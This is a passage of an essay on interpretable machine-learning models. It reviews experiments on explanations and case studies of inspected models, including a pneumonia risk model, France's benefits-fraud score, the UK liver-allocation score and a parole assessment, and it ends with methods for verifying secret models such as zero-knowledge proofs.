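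By this standard, a person can use the decision path of a loan-approval tree to verify how the tree reached its decision, or that an approval broke the lender's policy on arrears, but not that the applicant will repay. Most experiments on explanations test this last kind of claim, so their poor results aren't evidence against using a readable model to check the other two.

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer. An explanation that misdescribes how a model found its answer can still help if it proves the answer right. The weights of a large linear model may be faithful but not help anyone judge one case. This conclusion conflicts with Rudin's emphasis on the true calculation, but her aim differs from theirs, and someone who wants to know what the model computes does need a faithful explanation.

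### Testing the theory

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and sorted them by whether the explanation allowed the person to verify the answer.

| Did person and AI together beat both alone? | Explanation allowed checking | Explanation did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Yes, but they also did so without explanations | 0 | 3 |
| No | 0 | 21 |

Eighteen of the 29 results, including the apartment experiments, involve feature importance, and none of these 18 is a clear success. The five clear successes are the maze task and four question-answering tasks.

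If five of the 29 explanations were labelled checkable at random, the chance of picking exactly the five successes would be about 1 in 119,000. But Fok and Weld don't say who assigned the labels or whether those people already knew the results, which makes the perfect match much less impressive. In two tasks that look very similar, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. The table lists the arguments as checkable in the study that found a benefit and as uncheckable in the one that didn't. There may be a good reason for this, since the successful study let people interact with the AI, but such a reason is easier to find once the results are known. A fairer test would have raters who had not seen the results judge how quickly each explanation lets someone check an answer.

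We also can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the explanations and how much to the tasks. The successful tasks have answers that a person can look up or trace, while many of the failures involve predicting re-arrest, loan repayment or income. Fok and Weld accept that some tasks limit what any explanation can do, because nobody can verify a future event in advance.

Part of Fok and Weld's theory is nearly true by definition. If an explanation lets people recognise right answers with little effort, they should make better decisions, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that this may seem self-evident. The theory's more informative claim is that an accurate account of a model's reasoning usually isn't enough to improve decisions. The apartment experiments support this claim, since people saw the model's exact coefficients and still accepted bad price predictions.

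The theory is not always straightforward to apply. In a variation on the maze, the AI recommends the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld expect that showing only a route to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. A person could then compare the three lengths at a glance, but would still have to trust that each route shown is the shortest to its exit.

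Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a loan officer accepts a model's predictions that two applicants with identical records will repay, and one defaults. By that definition, the officer was right to accept one prediction and wrong to accept the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the model or their own judgment. For the apartments, that would mean following the model on ordinary layouts and departing from it on strange ones.

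### Experiments since 2023

More recent work has not found a large benefit from showing people the model. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model was a generalized additive model with an average error of about 80 bikes. Roughly half saw the model's curves. Some had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all, some could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely.

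| | Curves shown | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to use the model | 63.9% | 60.2% |
| Average error (bikes) | 108.8 | 115.9 |

(The first row leaves out people who could change the predictions freely, since they had no such choice.) Neither difference was significant, though people who saw the curves had lower average errors at every level of control. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect this small would take about 1,300 participants, so their experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Letting people adjust the predictions had a clearer effect, raising the share who used the model from 51% to 74% and significantly reducing errors.

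Even people who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, so they mostly did worse than the model alone. Sixty-eight of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. Some may have been lucky, since each made only 20 predictions, but it remains possible that some people can correct a model they can adjust.

Complementary performance is easiest to detect when people and the model are similarly accurate. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) therefore used the task of predicting whether university students would drop out, at which both people and the AI were expected to be good but imperfect. The researchers limited the training of their linear model so that it would make enough mistakes to study. In the apartment and bike experiments, the model was usually more accurate than the participants, so they had fewer opportunities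 to improve on its predictions.

Two meta-analyses, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022 and Haag in 2024, cover a wider range of studies. Rosenberger and colleagues report that neither found that the explanations themselves improved people's performance. They also cite a 2022 study by Aslan and colleagues as evidence that explanations can help when tailored to the user and the task. An average across many studies could hide such cases, much as Bell and colleagues' averages combined people who were confused with people who were not.

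### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists and auditors look for faults in a whole model, rather than judging one case at a time as a loan officer does. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied this work in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They planted faults in census data on income and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model trained on the data. Six used a GAM with plotted curves, and five used SHAP plots of a black box with almost the same accuracy.

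One of the faults involved missing values. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average age in the data. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38, which appeared as a spike in the plots.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 |
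| Education recorded in two features | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| Data from 1994, possibly out of date | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests as noticing the problem, so these numbers are high estimates. The ten out of eleven is also less impressive because they had asked directly whether the 1994 model would work on current data. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

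Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who again used either a GAM or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the plots so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, especially if they used a GAM, but they were no less likely to call it ready for deployment. Few people in any group said that anything looked suspicious, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready.

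GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. However, very few people in either group understood the plots in detail. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on the plot for a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the plots of individual features.

### From lay participants to trained auditors

Fok and Weld limit their theory to decisions about individual cases and exclude auditing and debugging, where they think explanations may be more useful. The apartment experiments contain an example of this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read the model's coefficients and seen how much extra bathrooms added to the predicted price, so they knew the model would misprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They say this would have been harder to work out with a black box. But participants who saw the same coefficients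 were less likely to correct the price than those who didn't.

Like an auditor, the researchers were looking for a weakness in the model, could invent inputs to expose it, and did not have to price one apartment after another. An auditor can also use software to check a requirement on every possible input, and so can find a violation without noticing something odd in a plot. It is therefore risky to assume that being able to see how the model works would hinder an auditor as it hindered the participants.

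Training does not eliminate over-trust among data scientists. In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One person with two months' experience worried about the spike in income around ages 35 to 39, while another with four years' experience saw no problems in plots whose feature names the researchers had rearranged.

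Auditors can borrow some precautions from these experiments. They could write down what they expect a curve or coefficient to look like before they see it, as participants in the third apartment experiment did with prices. Software could flag unusual cases, as in the fourth experiment. An audit's manager could plant a few known faults, as Kaur and colleagues did, and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors miss most of them, their failure to find other faults is weak evidence that the model is sound.

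## Cases where real models were inspected

The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment had to find faults that the researchers had planted. People who inspect a real model don't know beforehand whether it has any faults. Documents about models from hospitals, welfare offices and a prison show what inspectors learned from a formula and what they had to find out in other ways.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

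In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A triage model that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without that treatment.

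The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they couldn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

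Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with some two-feature terms on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. About 11% of all these patients had died. The GAM's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in this model. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that nobody in the original project had recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients are treated earlier and get more care, but they say this needs investigation.

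The chest-pain pattern is a rare documented example of a fault that an earlier inspection missed. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based system of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so people reading its rules could not have found the pattern. Inspecting a readable model can only reveal the patterns it contains, and a less accurate model may lack patterns that a black box trained on the same data has learned.

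The GAM's curves also revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found no patients in that range in the data. Someone had apparently coded both normal and missing heart rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value.

Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because those patients had received the same care as the training patients. Removing the asthma term would probably have lowered the measured accuracy. The curve showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients could explain why.

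Repairing the model also takes some guesswork. Setting the asthma term to zero removes its effect on the predicted risk, but Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatic patients have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. An expert can redraw the term to raise the risk, but can't estimate the size of the increase from data in which hospitals treated nearly all of these patients aggressively. Withholding the treatment to find out would be unethical.

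*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for health insurers, even without repair. Insurers want to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and asthmatic patients do die less often under that care.

Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, was much harder to inspect because it had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. They looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each one's predicted risk most, instead of trying to read the whole model. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and all six terms were for drugs, mostly cancer treatments.

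Each term adds to the patient's *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. The six terms add up to 1.54. The paper says they triple the odds, but adding 1.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Any reader can catch this error because the paper prints the terms. The average patient's log-odds are about −2.3 and this patient's are 2.5, so the six terms account for less than a third of the difference. A doctor who found all six reasonable would have checked only a small part of the calculation.

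### The French benefits score

CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, oversees payments to 13.8 million households. Every month, a logistic regression estimates each household's risk of having been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Local offices use the resulting ranking to help decide whom to check.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the code of two older versions of the model used to score welfare beneficiaries, after the authority on access to public documents intervened. One version was used from 2010 and the other from 2014. The group reports in *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* that low income, unemployment and minimum-income benefit all raised the score. It also calculated scores for invented families with two children. Families on minimum benefits scored far higher than well-off ones, as did a family in which one parent worked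 while receiving a disability allowance. The group had to make up about thirty values per family, so it presents these scores as indicative only.

CNAF refused to release the version then in use, but it has since published the weights in an undated table, *Modèle DMDE 2018*. The weights are given as *odds ratios*, the factors by which a characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment, with everything else equal. The factor was 1.7 for a lone-parent family compared with a couple with children, 3.3 for a household that had been in a dispute with the agency in the past year, and 1.6 for a household whose head was a national of a country outside the EU. The last factor proves that the model would breach a requirement that nationality must not raise a household's score.

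The table also shows why an inspection of one version may not apply to the next. La Quadrature du Net had found that the disability allowance strongly raised scores when its amount depended on quarterly income. In the 2018 version, the factor for receiving that allowance is 0.5, which halves the odds, although other terms may offset this. The table itself also needs checking, because it lists an impossible 788% of households with a recent birth grant as having been overpaid.

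In January 2026, CNAF introduced a new version of its model and, for the first time, published the source code of the model in use. According to *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), CNAF kept logistic regression because people can read the effect of each variable. Nationality, sex, address, past checks and online behaviour are no longer in the formula.

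The factors in CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) let readers compare two invented households. The *activity bonus* in the table is a top-up for people on low wages.

| Feature | Household A | Factor | Household B | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | lone parent with a job | 1 | couple, both working | 0.8 |
| Benefits per month | €700 | 1.8 | €150 | 1 |
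| Activity bonus per month | €260 | 2.6 | none | 1 |
| Income | 0.8 times the minimum wage | 1 | 2.5 times the minimum wage | 0.4 |
| Changes in minimum-income entitlement over two years | 2 | 1.8 | none | 1 |
| All factors multiplied | | 8.4 | | 0.32 |

Both households have the reference value of 1 for the formula's other six features, such as self-employment, so household A's odds are about 26 times household B's. The note does not give the formula's constant, so these factors alone can't produce a probability. If B's chance of an overpayment were 2%, A's would be about 35%.

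This formula covers only the period since March 2025, when the agency began pre-filling claimants' income forms in most of France. A second formula covers earlier months, and CNAF averages the two scores, weighted by the number of months in each period. For a check in January 2026, 14 of the 24 months would typically fall under the second formula, so an accurate calculation requires both.

The second formula includes a feature for maintenance payments, such as those between separated parents. A diagram in CNAF's note lists these payments among the things that increase risk, but in the detailed table the factor is 1.9 both for households that declared maintenance and for those that declared they had none. Only households that made no declaration about maintenance have a factor of 1. The feature therefore seems to identify people who have to file quarterly income forms, whether or not they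 receive maintenance.

CNAF also offers a reason for almost every factor, but logistic regression can't confirm them, because coefficients don't show causes. For instance, households with a back-to-work plan have a factor of 0.9, which CNAF attributes to their regular contact with the benefits office. But 30% of these households had been overpaid, compared with 17% of the others. The factor is below 1 only after the formula accounts for their other characteristics.

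### Who ends up at the top of the French ranking

La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations are challenging the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Their evidence includes a study by CNAF's statisticians, who compared the top 5% of scores with all claimants in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing, reports that the same groups were over-represented under the 2018 and 2025 versions. These groups include people who receive support for raising a child without help from the other parent, and families who receive an allowance for a disabled child.

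The 2025 formula has no term for lone parenthood or disability, so nobody could have found this result by reading a single coefficient. The total amount of benefits may explain part of it. A household that receives more than €1,400 a month in benefits has a factor of 2.9 in the newer formula, and a family that qualifies for several allowances reaches that amount more easily.

According to the filing, CNAF replied that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. La Quadrature du Net counters that the study covered every claimant, so sampling error can't explain the result. It also calculates that score-based checks reach about 1.9% of households a year, which suggests that most of them come from the top 5%. The same groups are therefore probably over-represented among the people checked, though only records of the actual checks could confirm this. CNAF says it will monitor those records.

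In its explanatory note, CNAF accepts that the score targets poorer households more than richer ones. It argues that this is necessary because the benefits most prone to overpayment depend on income. It adds that the score targets households with no income less often, since they have less to declare wrongly, and that they would face more checks under random selection.

Some groups may be over-represented because they are overpaid more often, so over-representation alone doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. CNAF could test the predictions by comparing predicted and actual overpayments within each group, using households that it checks at random. It already has suitable data, since it trained the new model on 12,000 randomly selected households, 18% of which had an overpayment of the kind the score predicts. In February 2026, the court had yet to decide the separate question of whether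 the law allows the agency to concentrate its checks on these groups.

La Quadrature du Net had earlier called it pointless to argue over individual variables. It reasoned that errors are concentrated in complicated benefits for people with unstable incomes, so any model that looks for overpayments will single out those people, and the agency can always replace a sensitive variable with an acceptable one. The 2025 results support this argument. But readers could see from the published weights that the 2018 formula used nationality directly, which they could not have learned just from knowing that the model looked for overpayments.

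The formula also doesn't show how much influence the score has. In 2024, the score led to 46% of CNAF's on-site checks, the most intrusive kind. CNAF stresses that the score led to fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million checks that year, but 92% of the total were automatic comparisons of data. Staff make the final choice from a ranked list. According to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee quoted in La Quadrature du Net's filing, staff check almost all of the households in the top 1%.

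CNAF (2025) told the same committee that the new version had found a higher proportion of overpaid households than the 2018 version, and larger average overpayments. This evidence came from testing the predictions against outcomes. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication of the code but added that "transparency alone is not enough".

### Ranking patients for a liver transplant

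Since 2018, the UK has used a calculated score to offer many livers from deceased donors to patients on the national waiting list. Previously, it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its patients by need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the score was built from two statistical models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. Before the score was used, the researchers simulated who would have received livers in a group of patients whose data had not been used to build the models.

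NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating TBS estimates methods* defines the *transplant benefit score* as

estimated five-year survival with this donor's liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

Suppose a patient of 60 has an 80% chance of surviving five years with the liver and a 30% chance without it, while a patient of 30 has chances of 90% and 55%. The older patient's benefit is 50 percentage points and the younger patient's is 35, so the older patient ranks higher. Even if all four predictions are right, the younger patient might gain decades more life, which the score misses because it ignores everything after the fifth year. A reader can see this from the score's definition without knowing the coefficients.

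The definition doesn't show how many livers this would move from one age group to another, since that depends on who is on the list. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the score had redirected livers from younger to older patients, that mortality had become similar across the age range, and that fewer people died after a short time on the list. Whether the shift is a fault depends on what the scheme should achieve. The score seems to be working if the aim is to prevent deaths in the next few years, but a five-year limit is a poor way to maximise the years of life gained.

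Patients with liver cancer have a separate pair of models, which include the size and number of their tumours and the level of a protein in the blood. The scheme ranks these patients in the same list as everyone else. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating parameter estimates results*, the reference patient without cancer is a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who joined the list in 2006, and the reference patient with cancer is a 57-year-old man who joined in 2009.

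A cancer patient's place in the ranking therefore depends on whether two separately fitted sets of models give comparable scores. If the cancer models overestimated survival on the waiting list by ten points, every cancer patient would lose ten points of benefit and drop down the list, although each calculation would still look correct. Inspectors could detect this only by comparing predicted and actual survival in both groups. The agency examined how changing the reference year would affect listed patients' scores, and reported that the trends were inconsistent within and between the two groups.

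The agency has revised the score since its introduction. Taylor (2020) explains in *Updating parameter estimates* that the original models included factors only because they were clinically relevant, and that statisticians later tested which ones predicted survival. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that new estimates came into use in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in two committees, the agency set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though it was statistically significant. As with the asthma term, people could remove one effect without rebuilding the rest of the model.

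### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the city's public register, the model used 15 pieces of data and learned from historical applications. It was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), and journalists at Lighthouse Reports say it was designed to replicate the first screening by staff. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

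The city took more precautions than most. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that it chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones, consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, and adjusted the model when early tests showed ethnic bias. In a pilot on real applications, the model again showed bias, including against women, and was no more effective than the city's caseworkers. The city scrapped the model, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

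The EBM's curves could not show the bias that mattered here, which was that the model wrongly flagged one group more often than another. How often that happens depends on who applies as well as on the model. Suppose a model flags everyone with an irregular income, and 30% of honest female applicants have one, compared with 20% of honest male applicants. The model then wrongly flags honest women 1.5 times as often as honest men, but its curve for income doesn't show this. If different people apply next year, the gap can grow, shrink or reverse while the curve stays the same.

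The historical data was also a problem because a model can reproduce past screening decisions perfectly, along with any unfair suspicions behind them. Someone has to investigate flagged applications to learn whether they really contained errors, and some unflagged ones to learn what the model misses.

Amsterdam ran no black box alongside its EBM, so its experience doesn't show that an EBM is more biased than a black box. Openness was still useful because it let outsiders study the results. According to the feature published by the Pulitzer Center, the city gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants. But the decisive evidence came from the pilot, which the city would have needed with any kind of model.

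### A wrong answer in a parole assessment

All these inspections took the recorded facts about each person as given. Glenn Rodríguez's case depended on one of those facts. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, reports that a New York parole board denied Rodríguez parole in July 2016, after he had served 26 years in prison. At 16, he had taken part in an armed robbery in which a man died, but he had not broken a prison rule for ten years. The board cited his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment whose maker kept the weights secret.

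Rodríguez noticed that the prison employee who filled in his assessment had answered "yes" to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" To get the answer changed, he wanted to show that it affected his score. If the formula had been published, he could have changed that one value and recalculated the score, as a reader can do with the French odds ratios.

Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When another man's "yes" to that question was changed to "no" in a reassessment, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that the question had a large effect, although two other people's results can't establish exactly what Rodríguez's score would have been.

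Publishing the formula would have spared Rodríguez this investigation, but he would still have needed his disciplinary record, and someone willing to compare it with the form, to show that the "yes" was wrong. Even that comparison might not settle the answer, because the question asks for an opinion. Rodríguez found that some prisoners who had been violent in the previous two years had received a "no". Scores could therefore depend on which employee had filled in the form, even if every score was calculated correctly.

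The prison employee responsible for the assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody corrected the score. Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the same "high risk" rating and explained why it didn't represent him. The board granted him parole. Neither its decision, the formula nor the form can show whether the corrected score would have been right about his future behaviour.

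### How many faults do inspectors miss?

People found the asthma rule and the nationality factor by reading the models, so inspection does sometimes reveal serious faults. These cases can't show how often it works, because researchers publish the surprising curves they notice, campaigners publish evidence that supports their position, and inspectors who find nothing have less reason to write about it. Faults that everyone missed also go unreported. Researchers found the chest-pain pattern only because they returned to the same data twenty years later with a different model.

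These accounts also come from people with an interest in the cases. Caruana and colleagues were promoting the kind of model they had used, while CNAF and La Quadrature du Net were on opposite sides of a court case. Anyone can check part of what each side says against the published weights, but the French filing's account of the internal study relies on documents that the two sides interpret differently.

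An organisation could estimate its own miss rate by having two people inspect the same model separately. Suppose one finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second inspector found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the eight faults that inspector found are also 40% of all the faults, the model has about 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to notice the obvious ones, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

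## Checking a model that its owner does not fully disclose

Inspectors of the French benefits score could eventually read its weights, but a rejected loan applicant usually receives only a letter with the lender's reasons, and the lender would prefer its decision to stand. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that prefers to send an explanation the customer can't contest, because an accurate one could help the customer prove discrimination in court.

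An applicant who relies on the lender's letter has to trust that the explanation is faithful to the model, that this model made the decision, and that the lender's facts about the applicant are right. Post hoc explanations are especially weak evidence here, because an owner can manipulate them to hide problems in the model, and even explanations given in good faith miss part of what a black box does. An interested party's assurance does little to make a claim verifiable in Brundage and colleagues' sense.

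A model's owner who wants people to believe its explanations can publish the whole model, publish parts of it, or keep it secret and prove claims about it.

### Publishing the whole model

Suppose the lender publishes its linear model, which approves an application when −1 + 2*s* + *i* − *a* ≥ 0. An applicant with an adequate income, no savings and a record of arrears is refused, and can check the refusal in four steps.

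1. Ask for the values the lender recorded, and compare them with bank statements and credit records. Here they are *s* = 0, *i* = 1 and *a* = 1.
2. Multiply each value by its coefficient, which gives 0, 1 and −1.
3. Add these to the intercept: −1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = −1.
4. Compare the total with the threshold. It is below zero, so the formula refuses the loan, in agreement with the letter.

If the arrears belong to someone with a similar name, the correct value of *a* is 0 and the score rises to 0, which is enough for approval. The applicant then knows which error to report and that correcting it would change the decision.

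That the formula agrees with the letter is only weak evidence that the lender uses this formula. There are 256 ways to assign approvals and refusals to the eight kinds of applicant, and in half of them this kind is refused. Applicants can learn more by pooling their letters. If the lender departs from its published formula for 5% of applicants, a group that recalculates 59 randomly chosen decisions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. People who volunteer their letters are not a random sample, though, so it would be better for an auditor to draw the sample from the lender's files.

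Publication also lets anyone check whether the model meets a requirement for every possible input, or notice that it uses a forbidden factor, such as nationality in the French weights. But it also lets the lender's competitors copy the formula and lets applicants tailor their answers to it, like the young man in Rousseeuw's example who changed the purpose of his loan.

### Publishing one rule at a time

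Rudin, who had argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, later worked on how to keep such models secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) starts from the risk that competitors will copy a company's model. A competitor can send many invented applications to a lender's model, record the decisions, and train a copy on them. Explanations make this faster, especially faithful ones, because a true rule reveals the decision for everyone it covers. Zhong and colleagues worry that companies unable to protect an interpretable model will keep using black boxes and unfaithful explanations.

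Faithful Defense works on models written as a list of rules, which refuse anyone who meets at least one rule. Any decision tree can be written this way. The lender's model becomes two rules: refuse people with no savings and a low income, and refuse people with no savings and arrears. The applicant above meets only the second. Quoting that rule would reveal the decision for two of the eight kinds of applicant. The lender could instead give the reason as "arrears, no savings and an adequate income". The model also refuses everyone who fits this description, but it reveals the decision only for the applicant's own kind.

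Faithful Defense starts with a rule that the applicant meets and adds a limited number of other conditions that are also true of the applicant, chosen so that as few people as possible in the training data meet them all. Finding the best set of conditions is NP-hard, but a program can add one condition at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining people. The resulting set provably excludes at least 63% as many people as the best set would. When an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the program sends it again and reveals nothing new.

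Zhong and colleagues tested padded explanations, with up to three added conditions, on three sets of credit data against a simulated attacker that made 2,000 queries. The padded explanations covered fewer of the test cases that needed an explanation than either the original rules or rules with random conditions added. On two of the data sets, the attacker's copy usually agreed with the real model less often when it was built from padded explanations than when it was built from either alternative, and sometimes the padded explanations helped the attacker hardly more than no explanation. The advantage was less clear on the third data set. The one-at-a-time method usually took less than a tenth of a second.

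They also compared the padded rules with explanations from LIME. On the three data sets, 20%, 16% and 3% of the test cases that the model would not have refused still fitted one of LIME's explanations for a refusal. None could fit a padded rule for a refusal, because each padded rule contains a complete rule from the model.

Padding adds unnecessary conditions to a reason, the reverse of trimming a decision path to a sufficient reason. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a lender's model refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, but the lender tells an applicant that the reason is an income below that level and an age of 20 or under. Zhong and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20 without changing any decisions. The defence is logically sound, but a 20-year-old applicant might wait a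 year, apply again, and be refused for the same low income.

They suggest that people could use these explanations to check their data, appeal, or improve their situation. Checking data is realistic, because the explanation lists facts that the applicant can compare with the records. The padding makes the explanation less useful for improving the applicant's situation. The explanation also comes with a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, so an applicant who fixes everything on the list may still be refused.

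An explanation padded with unnecessary conditions is also harder to refute. Any approved applicant with arrears and no savings can disprove the claim "Everyone with arrears and no savings is refused." The more conditions the lender adds, the fewer people could provide a counterexample. The method guarantees a faithful explanation only if the lender runs it honestly on the model that makes the decisions, and the applicant still can't see that model.

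### Proving things about a secret model

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The first tool is a *commitment*. The lender runs its model through a program that produces a short string of characters, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender can't later swap in a different model that fits it.

The second tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The friend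 becomes convinced that the balls differ, without learning which is red. In the machine-learning systems described here, the owner produces a proof as a small file that the customer's computer can check.

For a decision tree, the hidden data are the tests and leaves. The lender could prove that the tree it committed to has a path that fits the applicant's values and ends in a refusal, and the applicant would learn the outcome but not the path. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2020) covers proofs of single predictions and of a hidden tree's accuracy. A proof of accuracy uses cases with known outcomes, so it gives some evidence about whether the tree's predictions come true. The strength of that evidence depends on how the cases were chosen, because a lender that knew them before committing to the tree could have trained the tree on them.

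Yadav and colleagues' system, ExpProof, lets customers check how the bank calculated an explanation. The bank commits once to its model and to the settings of the explanation method, a variant of LIME. Each customer then receives a prediction, an explanation and a proof that the bank calculated the explanation correctly, by the stated method, from the committed model that it uses for everyone.

LIME relies on altered versions of the customer's case, and a bank that chose them alone could pick ones that suit it. To prevent this, ExpProof has the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the altered cases. Finding LIME's best-fitting linear model inside a proof would be slow. Checking a fit takes less work, so the bank fits the model separately and proves only that no other fit could be better by more than a small margin.

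They tested the system on three data sets, including the German credit data, with small neural networks and with random forests of five or six trees. Ordinary LIME gives little information when every altered version of a case gets the same decision, so they also built a version that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The average resource use for the neural networks was as follows.

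| | LIME | LIME near a change of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the bank to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time for the customer to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The customer's part takes little enough computation to run on a phone. The bank's part is practical for loans but takes substantial computation. The tests ran on a server with 64 processors. At 1.17 minutes per application, 10,000 applications a day would keep about eight such servers busy around the clock. Larger models would presumably need more computation.

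The proof shows the customer that a LIME explanation was calculated correctly, but the explanation is still an approximation and may not be faithful to the model. Yadav and colleagues also say that the system gives no protection if the owner trained the committed model dishonestly. Protecting against that would require a proof of how the owner trained it. Researchers are working on such proofs, and *ZKBoost* (2026) offers one for XGBoost. None of these proofs shows that the inputs were right. If the bank has recorded someone else's arrears as the customer's, the proof will still pass, just as a published formula would have given Glenn Rodríguez the wrong score from the wrong answer on his form.

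Zero-knowledge proofs would be put to better use on an interpretable model, because a lender could quote one of the model's actual rules and prove that it belongs to the committed model, without any approximation. Yadav and colleagues cite a classic theorem that such a proof exists for any statement whose evidence a computer can check quickly, and "this rule is in the committed model" is such a statement.

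Requirements on a single tree qualify too, because one pass through the leaves is enough to check them. A lender could therefore prove that its secret tree refuses everyone with a debt share of 50% or more. Large ensembles are harder because there may be no short evidence that a requirement has no counterexamples, even though any given counterexample is quick to check.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

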